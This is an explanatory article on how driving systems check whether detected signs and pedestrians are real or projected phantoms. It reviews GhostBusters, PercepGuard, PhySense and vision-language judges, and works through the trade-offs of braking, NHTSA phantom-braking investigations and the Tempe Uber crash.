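A lens ghost's position helps distinguish it from a real object. Man and colleagues found that a ghost and its lamp always lie on a line through the centre of the image, and that their distances from the centre have a fixed ratio. The ghost therefore moves when the lamp moves across the image, whereas a real sign does not.

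None of these images occludes its background, as a solid body would by hiding what is behind it. GhostBusters includes separate tests of light and surface that could pick up some of the traces, but an ordinary detector has no step that checks whether the background stops at the outline. People are not especially good at noticing this either, since the viewers tested by Biederman and colleagues missed this kind of violation most often.

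## Checks that test whether a detected object is plausible

When a lane marking shows through a projected figure's legs, a car can use that clue only if its software checks for it. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues built GhostBusters to check road signs for such clues. For each sign a detector finds, GhostBusters decides from camera images alone whether the sign is real or a phantom.

To choose what to test, the group compared hundreds of phantoms with real objects by eye and listed seven properties that might distinguish them: size, viewing angle, focus, surroundings, surface, light and depth. GhostBusters tests the last four. It doesn't use radar or lidar because, the group argue, driving systems rely on the camera to avoid fatal mistakes such as missing a pedestrian.

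### How GhostBusters examines a sign

When the detector draws a box around a sign, GhostBusters crops the sign and the area around it from the frame. It then makes four versions of this crop and passes each to its own small convolutional network.

| Network | Input | What can reveal a fake |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign blanked out | A place where signs don't stand, such as the sky |
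| Surface | The sign in full colour | Leaves or bricks showing through the sign |
| Light | The brightness of each pixel in the sign | More light than a real sign would reflect |
| Depth | Optical flow, which is how far each part of the image has moved between frames | A sign that moves together with the scenery behind it |

For the light network, brightness means the highest of a pixel's three colour values. A red pixel of 200, 30 and 30 becomes 200, and a white pixel of 210, 210 and 210 becomes 210, so the lettering of a stop sign nearly disappears and mainly the overall brightness remains. The optical flow is a colour picture that shows the direction and amount of movement. It reveals depth through parallax, which requires the car to be moving.

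The inner layers of each of the four networks turn its input into a list of numbers before the network produces its output. GhostBusters joins these four lists, rather than taking a vote of the four outputs, and passes them to a combining network that classifies the object as real or fake.

The four networks give differing verdicts on 90 per cent of the images, so a vote would often be split. The group consider this a strength because it shows that the networks respond to different things. But a sign is either real or fake, so at least one network is wrong whenever the verdicts differ. That means an average of at least 0.9 wrong verdicts per image, or an error rate of at least 22.5 per cent across the four networks. The final decision is nearly always correct, so the combining network must have learned when to rely on each one.

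The group separated the four properties because a single network might learn only the most obvious difference, such as a projection's unusual brightness, and then accept a fake that lacks it. They also tested the check against eight known methods of computing patterns optimised to evade it. Under these attacks, the committee's accuracy was on average more than 50 per cent higher than the individual networks'.

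### A near-perfect score on signs at night

The group collected images of real signs by driving around city streets at night with a dashboard camera, and images of fake signs by driving past signs projected onto nine surfaces. Together these gave 20,432 images for training and 5,108 for testing. The context network used a separate set of 20,658 road images with the centre blanked out. The blank covered a real sign in some images and a part of the scene without a sign in the others.

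At a threshold that accepted every real sign in the test, GhostBusters detected 99.4 per cent of the phantoms, compared with 97.6 per cent for a single network. The comparison slightly favours GhostBusters, because the single network trained without the additional context images.

The group also combined GhostBusters with the seven sign detectors that had accepted between 81.2 and 99.7 per cent of the fakes. With the check in place, the detectors accepted fewer than 1 per cent on average. Their summary gives a figure of 0.01 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with GhostBusters' miss rate of 0.6 per cent. At that rate, about 0.5 to 0.6 per cent of the fakes should get through, unless the detectors reject nearly all the ones GhostBusters misses.

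The check has about one million parameters and takes 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, so a car could run it on every detection or only on urgent ones.

The check may still reject some real signs, even though it raised no false alarms in the test. If it wrongly rejects a share *p* of real signs, the chance that it rejects none of *n* independent signs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is at least 5 per cent as long as *p* is no more than about 3/*n*. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, the true rate could therefore be close to 0.06 per cent, or about 600 rejected signs per million. Many of the images showed fakes, and if only half showed real signs, the upper limit would be about 1,200 per million.

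These limits also assume that every image shows a different sign, but a camera in a moving car records the same sign many times. If each sign appeared in 20 images, the 5,108 images would show only about 255 signs, and finding no errors on those would be compatible with an error rate of 1.2 per cent. The group also set the threshold so that there would be no false alarms. If they used the test images to set it, the result would be somewhat too favourable.

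The test was also narrow. Training and test images came from the same drives, so the result can't show how well GhostBusters would handle a new surface or a different projector. All the fakes were projections, and all the real signs were recorded after dark. A television screen or a printed lottery advertisement might leave quite different traces. The light network would probably help little with a print, which reflects light much as a real sign does.

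The group also did not test the check on pedestrians, although a projected pedestrian had made the Tesla brake. The context network would be harder to adapt to pedestrians than the other networks. A real sign usually has a post, which stays visible when the sign is blanked out. People have no post and can stand almost anywhere on a street, so their surroundings provide much less evidence.

### Comparing an object with its neighbours

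A co-occurrence test compares an object with the other objects in the image, whereas GhostBusters' context network looks only at the area around one sign. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (Acharya, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a co-occurrence test that predicts an object's class twice, once from only the pixels in the object's box and once from those pixels plus the classes, positions and sizes of the neighbouring boxes. If the object fits the scene, the two predictions should roughly agree.

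The test measures their disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. If *p*(*c*) is the probability of class *c* from the box alone and *q*(*c*) the probability with the neighbours included, it is

D = Σ_c *p*(*c*) ln[*p*(*c*)/*q*(*c*)]

Suppose there are only two classes, elephant and sofa. For an elephant in a living room, the box alone might give a probability of 0.9 for elephant, and the neighbours might reduce this to 0.05, for a divergence of about 2.4. For a sofa in the same room, the neighbours might raise the probability of sofa from 0.9 to 0.95, for a divergence of about 0.02. A threshold between these two values would flag the elephant but not the sofa.

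Acharya and colleagues trained the system on ordinary COCO photographs and tested it on 106,036 images with objects pasted where they didn't belong. They report the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen misplaced object gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The system's AUC was 0.980, but only 0.589 without the part that models the neighbours' classes and positions.

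Another result raises doubts about the test images. As a baseline, Acharya and colleagues treated low confidence as a sign that an object was out of context, which gave an AUC of 0.043. The pasted objects must therefore nearly always have had higher confidence than the normal ones, and flagging the most confident objects instead would have scored 0.957. Acharya and colleagues take the result to mean that confidence is unreliable, but a score so far below 0.5 is almost as informative as one close to 1.

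The pasted objects may have been unusually large and complete, whereas ordinary COCO photographs contain many small and half-hidden ones. That would also make the main test easier, because the divergence tends to be larger when the prediction from the box alone is confident. The drop to 0.589 suggests that the neighbours did contribute, but the test probably wouldn't do as well on objects that are hard to see.

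*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes two further limits of co-occurrence tests: they need several objects in the scene, and they usually consider one image at a time. A "person" box in the middle of the road could be a pedestrian crossing in front of a stationary car, or it could be a moving vehicle that the detector has mislabelled. The neighbouring objects may be the same in both cases.

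A fake scene can also pass a co-occurrence test if its objects are consistent with each other, and a poster at a bus stop passes one by chance.

### Rules about appearing and moving

Some plausibility tests need a series of images. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes one that looks for flicker, because an object shouldn't keep appearing and disappearing in successive frames. Another method learns the usual size of bounding boxes at different places in the image and how their labels normally change over time.

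In a driving simulator, *PerceMon* (2021) required an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30 per cent. If overlap means intersection over union, a box 40 pixels wide can move sideways by 21 pixels between frames and still pass. The rule would catch a box that jumps across the image, but not the stop sign in the McDonald's advertisement, which stayed in one corner of the screen for half a second and then disappeared.

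A stricter rule could ignore signs until they had been visible for longer, but the car would then respond later to real signs too. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres during an extra half-second wait.

Developers can also write rules about the fixed properties of road signs. Man and colleagues mention an earlier method that checks whether a sign's colour, text and shape are consistent. Such a check could have rejected the wrongly coloured signs that the Mobileye device accepted, but not a projection with the right colours. No equally simple rule describes how a car or pedestrian moves, so Man and colleagues trained a network to learn this from recordings.

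### Motion that doesn't match the class

PercepGuard checks a detected object's class using a tracker that links the object's boxes from frame to frame. For each frame, it receives the box's horizontal and vertical position, height and width. It updates a running summary of the sequence and predicts a class from this summary, without using the picture. If the predicted class differs from the detector's, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

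For example, a vehicle ahead that the detector labels "person" may stay in the middle of the image while the car behind it travels at 40 miles per hour (64 km/h), which a pedestrian couldn't do. When the car is moving slowly, the bounding boxes alone are less informative, so a second version of PercepGuard also uses the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object.

On BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos, PercepGuard assigned the correct class to 95 per cent of objects and raised false alarms for the other 5 per cent. If it tracked 20 objects on a busy street, it would raise one false alarm on average. Man and colleagues therefore recommend warning the software that plans the car's movements instead of telling it to ignore the object.

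They also report that PercepGuard can decide after five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But the BDD100K recordings they used have only 5 frames a second, so five frames cover nearly a second of movement. At 30 frames a second, an object moves only a sixth as far between frames, so PercepGuard might need more frames to recognise the same motion.

The most relevant experiment used ordinary pictures. The researchers displayed them on a 40-inch monitor mounted on the back of a pickup truck, or projected them onto the truck from a car following it. A dashboard camera in the car recorded the scene, and YOLOv3 processed the recordings. The researchers counted a picture as accepted if YOLOv3 gave the intended class in three consecutive frames. In this experiment, PercepGuard also received the car's speed as input.

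| Picture | Device | Accepted by YOLOv3 | Accepted pictures that PercepGuard caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Monitor | 63.2% | 83.3% |
| People | Projector | 58.8% | 100% |
| Stop signs | Monitor | 40.0% | 100% |
| Stop signs | Projector | 20.0% | 100% |

PercepGuard missed two pictures of people, both when the vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour (3 km/h), a reasonable speed for a pedestrian. With two misses, the 83.3 per cent detection rate implies only about 12 accepted pictures in that row, so the percentages are rough. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 fakes overall, including optimised patterns.

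YOLOv3 accepted the stop signs less often than it accepted the people. Man and colleagues suggest that this was because the pictures of the signs had no pole. This may be right, but they didn't test a picture with a pole. They also say that some failures occurred because the driver had to refocus the projector as the distance changed.

PercepGuard would be well suited to catching the lottery number that the Mobileye device displayed as a speed limit, because real speed limit signs don't travel ahead of a car. It would probably also flag passengers printed on a moving bus. But the sequence of boxes contains no evidence that a person on a bus stop poster is a picture, because the poster's box changes as a car approaches in the same way as the box of a person standing still. The same is true of a pedestrian projected on the road, apart from any distortion in the figure's outline.

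Man and colleagues also tested optimised patterns that made YOLOv3 label cars as people. PercepGuard caught nearly all the patterns that weren't designed to evade it. When the patterns were also designed to deceive PercepGuard, its detection rate fell to 85.7 per cent for the largest ones. In simulated driving, where it also had the two speeds, it caught 99.4 per cent. The speeds helped because a pattern could change the shape of a box but not the car's speed.

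Other groups have had less success with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) built 147 sequences in which a detector mistook cars for pedestrians. On these, PercepGuard had an F1 score of 0.781 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), while the paper's own method scored between 0.812 and 0.834. A later comparison found a false-alarm rate of 23.3 per cent for PercepGuard, more than four times the rate originally reported. Both results came from researchers with a competing check, so neither test is neutral, but the difference is large enough to suggest that PercepGuard's performance depends heavily on the recordings and patterns used.

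### Adding size, texture and behaviour

*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the comparison with the high false-alarm rate. In its tests, PercepGuard's published program still caught 95.9 per cent of the misclassified objects, but it often labelled pedestrians and cyclists as vehicles. One reason was missing frames. When the detector briefly lost an object and found it again further on, PercepGuard treated the apparent jump as high speed.

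Their own check, PhySense, relies less on the boxes' movement. It first uses a network to estimate a three-dimensional box, in metres, from the camera images. It then gathers four kinds of evidence about the object's class:

- Size: how often objects of each class have such a height, width and length.
- Texture: the patterns of light and dark in small regions of the surface, which differ between metal and cloth, for example.
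- Behaviour: how the object moves over time, such as turning or standing still.
- Interaction: how the object and others respond to each other. A car following a vehicle keeps its distance even if a detector has labelled the vehicle "person".

PhySense chooses the set of labels that best fits all this evidence for the whole scene. It weights the evidence differently depending on the class, because some evidence is more useful for some objects than for others. If PhySense's label for an object differs from the detector's, it reports a misclassification and can suggest the correct class.

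On recorded and simulated drives, PhySense caught more than 99 per cent of the objects that YOLOv3 misclassified because of optimised patterns. It raised false alarms for about 5 per cent of correctly labelled objects in two of the three datasets and for none in the third. Yu and colleagues found that most mistakes were between cars and trucks, which would often make little difference to how a vehicle should respond. The check took 0.037 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about half a metre.

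The researchers removed each kind of evidence in turn and retrained the system to see which kind mattered most. With all the evidence included, PhySense restored the correct label for 98.3 per cent of the misclassified objects.

| Evidence removed | Correct labels restored |
|---|---|
| Size | 70.2% |
| Behaviour | 83.3% |
| Texture | 87.0% |
| Interaction | 88.6% |

Size mattered most, which makes sense when a car is mislabelled as a person. It would help much less with a life-size print of a person, because the system estimates size from a camera image and could give the printed figure the dimensions of the person in the photograph. The texture test might not help either, because a sharp photograph of a coat reproduces the texture of cloth. Yu and colleagues trained the test to distinguish classes of real objects, not cloth from paper.

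The researchers also recorded 8.6 hours of driving in a Tesla Model 3, with optimised patterns printed on paper, displayed on screens or projected onto vehicles. They used only the Tesla's cameras and processed the recordings with YOLOv3 and PhySense, so the results don't show how Tesla's own software would perform. The rate of restored labels was slightly lower than on the datasets, mainly because passing objects sometimes blocked the camera's view.

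In nearly all these experiments, the detector misclassified a real vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. Yu and colleagues did not test a picture shown where no real object of a tracked class was present, such as a person projected on an empty road. Interaction might provide a clue there, because other drivers would not slow down for the figure, but only if they were nearby and had noticed that it was fake.

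Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), in *VOGUES*, take a different approach and validate a tracked object by estimating its components. They report that optimised patterns had to be 30 times as strong as in earlier attacks on trackers to evade the check. Checking components makes sense against a pattern that makes a detector label a car as a person, because the pattern doesn't give the car arms or legs. It is less promising against a photograph of a person, which has both.

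### Memory in sign readers

A speed limit still applies after the car passes the sign, so a sign reader needs to store signs that are no longer in view. This memory changes the consequences of a detector's mistakes, although it isn't itself a plausibility check.

Suppose a sign is visible for 60 frames and the sign-reading system stores it after a single detection. If the detector finds the sign in only 5 per cent of frames, and the frames are independent, the system has a 95 per cent chance of storing it. An attempt to hide the sign would usually fail, even though the detector missed it in most frames. Storing signs this way also makes fakes more likely to be accepted. A fake that is also visible for 60 frames, and that the detector accepts in 1 per cent of them, has a 45 per cent chance of being stored. The display could then keep showing the sign long after the fake has disappeared from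 view.

Real frames are not independent, and a sign reader may require several detections before it stores anything. But the example shows why a detector's error rate per image can't be applied directly to a car. That rate may exaggerate how easily a real sign can be hidden and understate the effect of a brief fake.

A sign reader that also stores where it saw each sign could mark a sign as doubtful if it disappears while it should still be ahead of the car, although a passing lorry may have hidden a real one. The lottery number would fail for a different reason, because it kept moving with the car that carried it. Mobileye hasn't published whether its device makes such comparisons.

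### Vision-language models as judges

A check built from fixed tests may miss cases that its designers didn't think of. For example, a lorry might be carrying traffic lights to a building site. The lights are real and have the right size, surface and depth. If the lorry and the vehicle with the detector are both standing still, the lights' motion isn't suspicious either. To dismiss them, a system has to recognise that they are cargo.

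A vision-language model could help check whether a detection is plausible. A developer can ask it whether traffic lights control the road or whether a stop sign is part of a billboard. Unlike an ordinary detector, the model can identify an object as a picture of a stop sign, though it may not do so reliably.

In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models can detect physical errors in images. They used a graphics program to create 500 sets of simple indoor scenes, each with one correct image and ten altered versions. The alterations included a floating object, a missing shadow, a wrong reflection and an object that hid something in front of it. The models had to say whether each image was physically consistent, name any error, mark the affected area and explain the problem.

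The researchers tested three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Without training, LLaVA-1.5 reported errors in almost every image and recognised only 2 per cent of the correct images as correct. After training on the benchmark, it recognised 85.8 per cent of the correct images and 99.6 per cent of the altered ones. The other two models had similar results after training.

In the most revealing test, the researchers trained LLaVA on shadows that pointed the wrong way because of one type of error, then tested it on shadows made wrong by another. The program either moved the light or copied the shadow from another version of the scene. If LLaVA had learned what a correct shadow looks like, switching methods should have made little difference.

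| Test images | Correct or altered? (F1) | Which error? (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes, same methods | 94.8 | 64.0 |
| New shapes, materials and lighting | 86.7 | 52.4 |
| New methods of making the errors | 77.9 | 40.8 |
| Human judges, new scenes with the same methods | 96.0 | 82.0 |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and give each class equal weight. LLaVA's score for naming the error fell by 23.2 points with the new methods, far more than chance would explain. Esfahani and colleagues conclude that the model had learned some useful physical categories but also relied strongly on traces of how the images were made.

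GhostBusters could have the same problem. Its phantoms all came from projections onto nine surfaces, so its networks may have learned features of those recordings that other fakes lack. The equivalent test would be to train it on projections and then test it on signs shown on screens or in print.

LLaVA also had trouble telling related errors apart. In an earlier trial, it detected nearly every floating object but also labelled the images with impossible occlusion as floating objects.

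The benchmark is only indirect evidence about driving because it contains spheres, boxes and similar shapes in plain rooms, not posters or road signs. The researchers report the test with new methods only for LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, and larger and newer models may do considerably better. But a trained model that rejects 14 per cent of correct images would be unsuitable for checking every object on a street, and even LLaVA-1.5, which is small, has about 7,000 times as many parameters as GhostBusters.

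A vision-language model processes the text in an image along with the objects, so printed words can influence its answer. This helps when a caption shows that a figure belongs to an advertisement, but misleading words can steer the model towards a wrong judgement or action, even if nothing else in the scene supports it. GhostBusters' networks don't interpret language, so the meaning of a sentence printed beside a sign would not affect them.

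## The cost of rejecting real but unlikely objects

A car may brake needlessly if its plausibility check accepts a picture of a person as real, but it may hit a real person if the check rejects them for looking out of place. Because hitting someone is so much worse, the car should sometimes brake for an object that probably isn't there.

### When to brake

Let *p* be the probability that the object ahead is real, given everything the car's sensors have recorded. The car should brake when

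*p* × cost of hitting the object > (1 − *p*) × cost of needless braking

Suppose that hitting a person costs 1,000 and needless braking costs 10, in any unit. These numbers are invented, but they give a threshold of 10/1,010, so the car should brake whenever the chance that the person is real exceeds about 1 per cent. It should brake even for a figure that is 98 per cent likely to be a picture. (This probability is not the detector's confidence score.)

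A plausibility check must therefore overrule a detection only when the detection is almost certainly false. Suppose nine out of ten "person" boxes in the car's lane show real people, and a check rejects every fake but also a share *r* of the real people. After a rejection, the odds that the person is real are 9*r* to 1. The car can safely drive on only if these odds are below 1 to 100, which requires *r* to be below 1 in 900. Fakes are much rarer on an ordinary street. If 999 boxes in 1,000 show real people, the check can wrongly reject at most about 1 real person in 100,000.

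PercepGuard raises false alarms for 5 per cent of objects, which is far from this level. The test of GhostBusters was too small to show whether it reaches this level.

Real people sometimes end up in unlikely places, such as lying in a traffic lane after a fall. Detectors already miss more objects on unfamiliar backgrounds, and a check based on context would reject some of the unusual objects they do find.

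The rule oversimplifies the choice, because a car can also slow down gently while it collects more evidence. Slowing slightly does less harm than an emergency stop, so it makes sense at an even lower probability. The harm from a mistake also depends on the object. Missing a speed limit sign is usually much less serious than missing a person, so more mistakes are acceptable in a check on signs.

### What needless braking costs

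The main danger of needless braking is that the vehicle behind will hit the car. If a car suddenly slows by 20 miles per hour (32 km/h) and the driver behind brakes in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by about 13 metres. At 60 miles per hour (97 km/h), a driver following one second behind has a gap of 27 metres and avoids a collision, but a driver half a second behind has only 13 metres and may hit the car.

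Drivers call unexpected braking "phantom braking", although the cause is usually not a deliberate fake. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the agency opened an investigation into an estimated 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars in February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints of cars slowing unexpectedly while adaptive cruise control was on.

The investigation closed on 29 June 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 1,182 complaints to the regulator about 695,000 cars, and 25,731 reports to Tesla, some of them duplicates. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 miles per hour (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at motorway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road. They usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

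NHTSA closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard", but added that this did not mean there was no defect. Complaints had also become rare, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates in early 2022 to reduce the problem. Complaints are a poor measure of how often cars braked unexpectedly, though, since they also rose around news reports and a recall.

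Investigations of Honda's automatic emergency braking show more harm. In April 2024, NHTSA reported 1,294 complaints about unexpected braking in the CR-V and Accord. Including Honda's reports, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that "may relate" to the problem. CBT News, a trade publication, reported about 3 million vehicles and 2,876 total complaints. Honda suggested some customers may have misunderstood the system. Another investigation, described in NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, covers about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, with 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries.

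These crashes are alleged, and NHTSA had not established that needless braking caused each one. The Honda and Tesla figures are also hard to compare, because emergency braking is usually harsher than cruise control braking. None of the investigations identifies posters or projections as the cause, so they are evidence about the harm from needless braking but not about how often pictures trigger it.

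The average harm from needless braking may also be too low a figure for a deliberate attack, because an attacker can choose the moment. If a heavy lorry is close behind and the harm is 500 instead of 10, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to 33 per cent. A car that monitors the traffic behind could adjust its threshold, but it would then be less likely to brake for a real person. If the threshold stayed at 1 per cent, an attacker could easily stop the car with a picture, which would only have to raise the estimated chance of an obstacle slightly.

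### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo XC90, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs a timeline of what the system detected.

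| Seconds before impact | Class given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, from lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
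| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified the woman walking steadily across the road as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the class changed, so it kept treating her as a new object. When it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to predict any movement, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as traffic there normally does.

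Uber's system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. During the delay, the system could confirm the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but the system did not warn the operator until the second had passed. It was also designed not to brake at its maximum just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

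Uber had some reason to worry about sudden braking. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car, but the NTSB doesn't report whether any of the test cars had braked needlessly.

The delay explains only part of the speed at impact. Uber also limited the increase in braking to 5 metres per second squared each second. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. If it had started braking then, within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 miles per hour (48 to 56 km/h) instead of 39 (63 km/h). With the faster increase in braking that Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been a little over 20 miles per hour (32 km/h).

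Braking earlier would have helped far more. When radar first detected the woman, the car was about 108 metres away, and even gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 98 metres. But she was not yet in its path, and a car that braked like this for every object beside its lane would make little progress. To brake early only when necessary, the system needed to predict that she would keep walking.

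Volvo's own emergency braking was inactive because Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

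### What follows from the Tempe report

The NTSB writes that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" and gives this as the reason the system neither classified the woman as a pedestrian nor correctly predicted her path. This is the strongest evidence in the report that it is dangerous to build assumptions about where people belong into a driving system.

But the report doesn't explain how the missing crosswalk affected the classification. According to its description, the system could predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, so being in an unexpected place did not rule out that class. The bicycle may also have made classification harder, since a person pushing one doesn't look like an ordinary pedestrian or a cyclist.

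The system had detected the woman but had not labeled her a pedestrian, so the crash is also not a case of a plausibility check rejecting a correct detection. The NTSB names the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, not the system's design. It concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators, and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

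Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so even an event that happened on one trip in 1,000 would have happened to the fleet about 50 times.

After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because Uber made several changes at once, the simulation can't isolate the most important one. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was now testing at no more than 25 miles per hour (40 km/h), compared with 45 (72 km/h) before the crash.

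### When the sensors disagree

When the Model X braked for a projected pedestrian, its camera data conflicted with the data from its other sensors. Nassi and colleagues suggest that the car braked because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, but they inferred this from its behaviour and had no access to the rules Tesla used to combine the data.

The car might also have braked without any special policy, because a sensor detecting nothing is good evidence that nobody is there only if it would have detected a real person. Radar reflects less strongly from people than from cars. Ultrasonic sensors work only at close range (5 metres on Uber's test cars), so they can't detect a pedestrian further away.

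Suppose the camera alone makes the odds of a real person 9 to 1, and radar misses one real person in five. If radar detects nothing, the odds fall to 1.8 to 1, which is still a 64 per cent chance that somebody is there. This is far above the 1 per cent threshold, so the car should brake. The car could justifiably ignore the camera only if radar missed fewer than 1 real person in 900.

Developers who pair a camera with a second sensor can let either one trigger braking or require both to agree. Suppose that each sensor misses 5 per cent of real people and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 empty scenes, and that their errors are independent.

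| Rule | Real people missed | False alarms per million empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor detects a person | 0.25% | 1,999 |
| Brake only if both detect a person | 9.75% | 1 |

If a missed person counts as 1,000 units of harm and a false alarm as 10, braking when either sensor detects a person reduces total harm only if the car meets more than about 210 people in its path per million scenes. If it meets fewer, the false alarms do more total harm than missing those people would. The braking rule still holds for each decision, but with these error rates and so few people in the road, a detection by one sensor alone would usually be false. Developers need to make each sensor more reliable, because changing how the detections are combined only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

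Real systems usually combine the evidence in more detail than this. Uber's system, for example, prioritized some sensors over others and gave more weight to recent detections. Agreement between sensors also doesn't prove that an object is real. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) uses simulation to study coordinated deception of cameras and lidar.

### What lidar adds

Lidar can provide better evidence that an object is only a flat picture than a lack of radar detections can. If a pedestrian is only projected on the road, the laser pulses pass through the space where the body would be and return from the asphalt. This shows that the space is empty, at least where enough pulses cross it.

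Lidar can also easily separate a real pedestrian standing 1 metre in front of a parked bus from a figure printed on its side, because it typically measures distance to within a few centimetres. Parallax from a moving camera was weakest in this case. Lidar works in darkness too. In Tempe, radar and lidar detected the woman more than five seconds before impact, while she became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before.

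Lidar is less useful for road signs because a real sign is also flat. It can show that a projected sign has no separate plate or that a sign on a television is part of a larger panel, but it can't distinguish a printed copy on a metal plate from a real sign.

The Tempe car, which had lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, detected an object in good time but still predicted the wrong path for it.

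### Camera-only and lidar-equipped fleets

Tesla switched the Model 3 and Model Y from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data on phantom braking coincided with this change. The timing suggests a link, but it doesn't show that removing the radar caused the braking. The later decline in complaints shows that phantom braking could become much rarer without restoring the radar.

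A camera-only car must infer depth from images, for example by comparing successive frames. This can be enough, as when a Cybertruck stopped for a wall with a road printed on it, but the cameras need a clear view. NHTSA's investigation *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million Teslas and examines whether their software detects when poor visibility has impaired it and warns the driver appropriately. The preliminary stage closed in March 2026.

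Waymo's robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so they have a direct measurement to compare with a printed or projected person. This should make such fakes easier to reject, but NHTSA's complaint figures can't show whether needless braking is rarer in lidar-equipped fleets. The figures count owners' reports rather than needless stops per mile, and a robotaxi passenger has less reason than an owner to report a defect.

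Cars with lidar still need cameras to read signs and traffic lights. Many robotaxis also use detailed maps, as Uber's test cars did. Uber's map recorded the signs and traffic signals along each route, so a system could check a detected stop sign against the map. This would help it reject a stop sign pictured in an advertisement. A temporary stop sign at roadworks would also be missing from the map, but the car would need to obey it.
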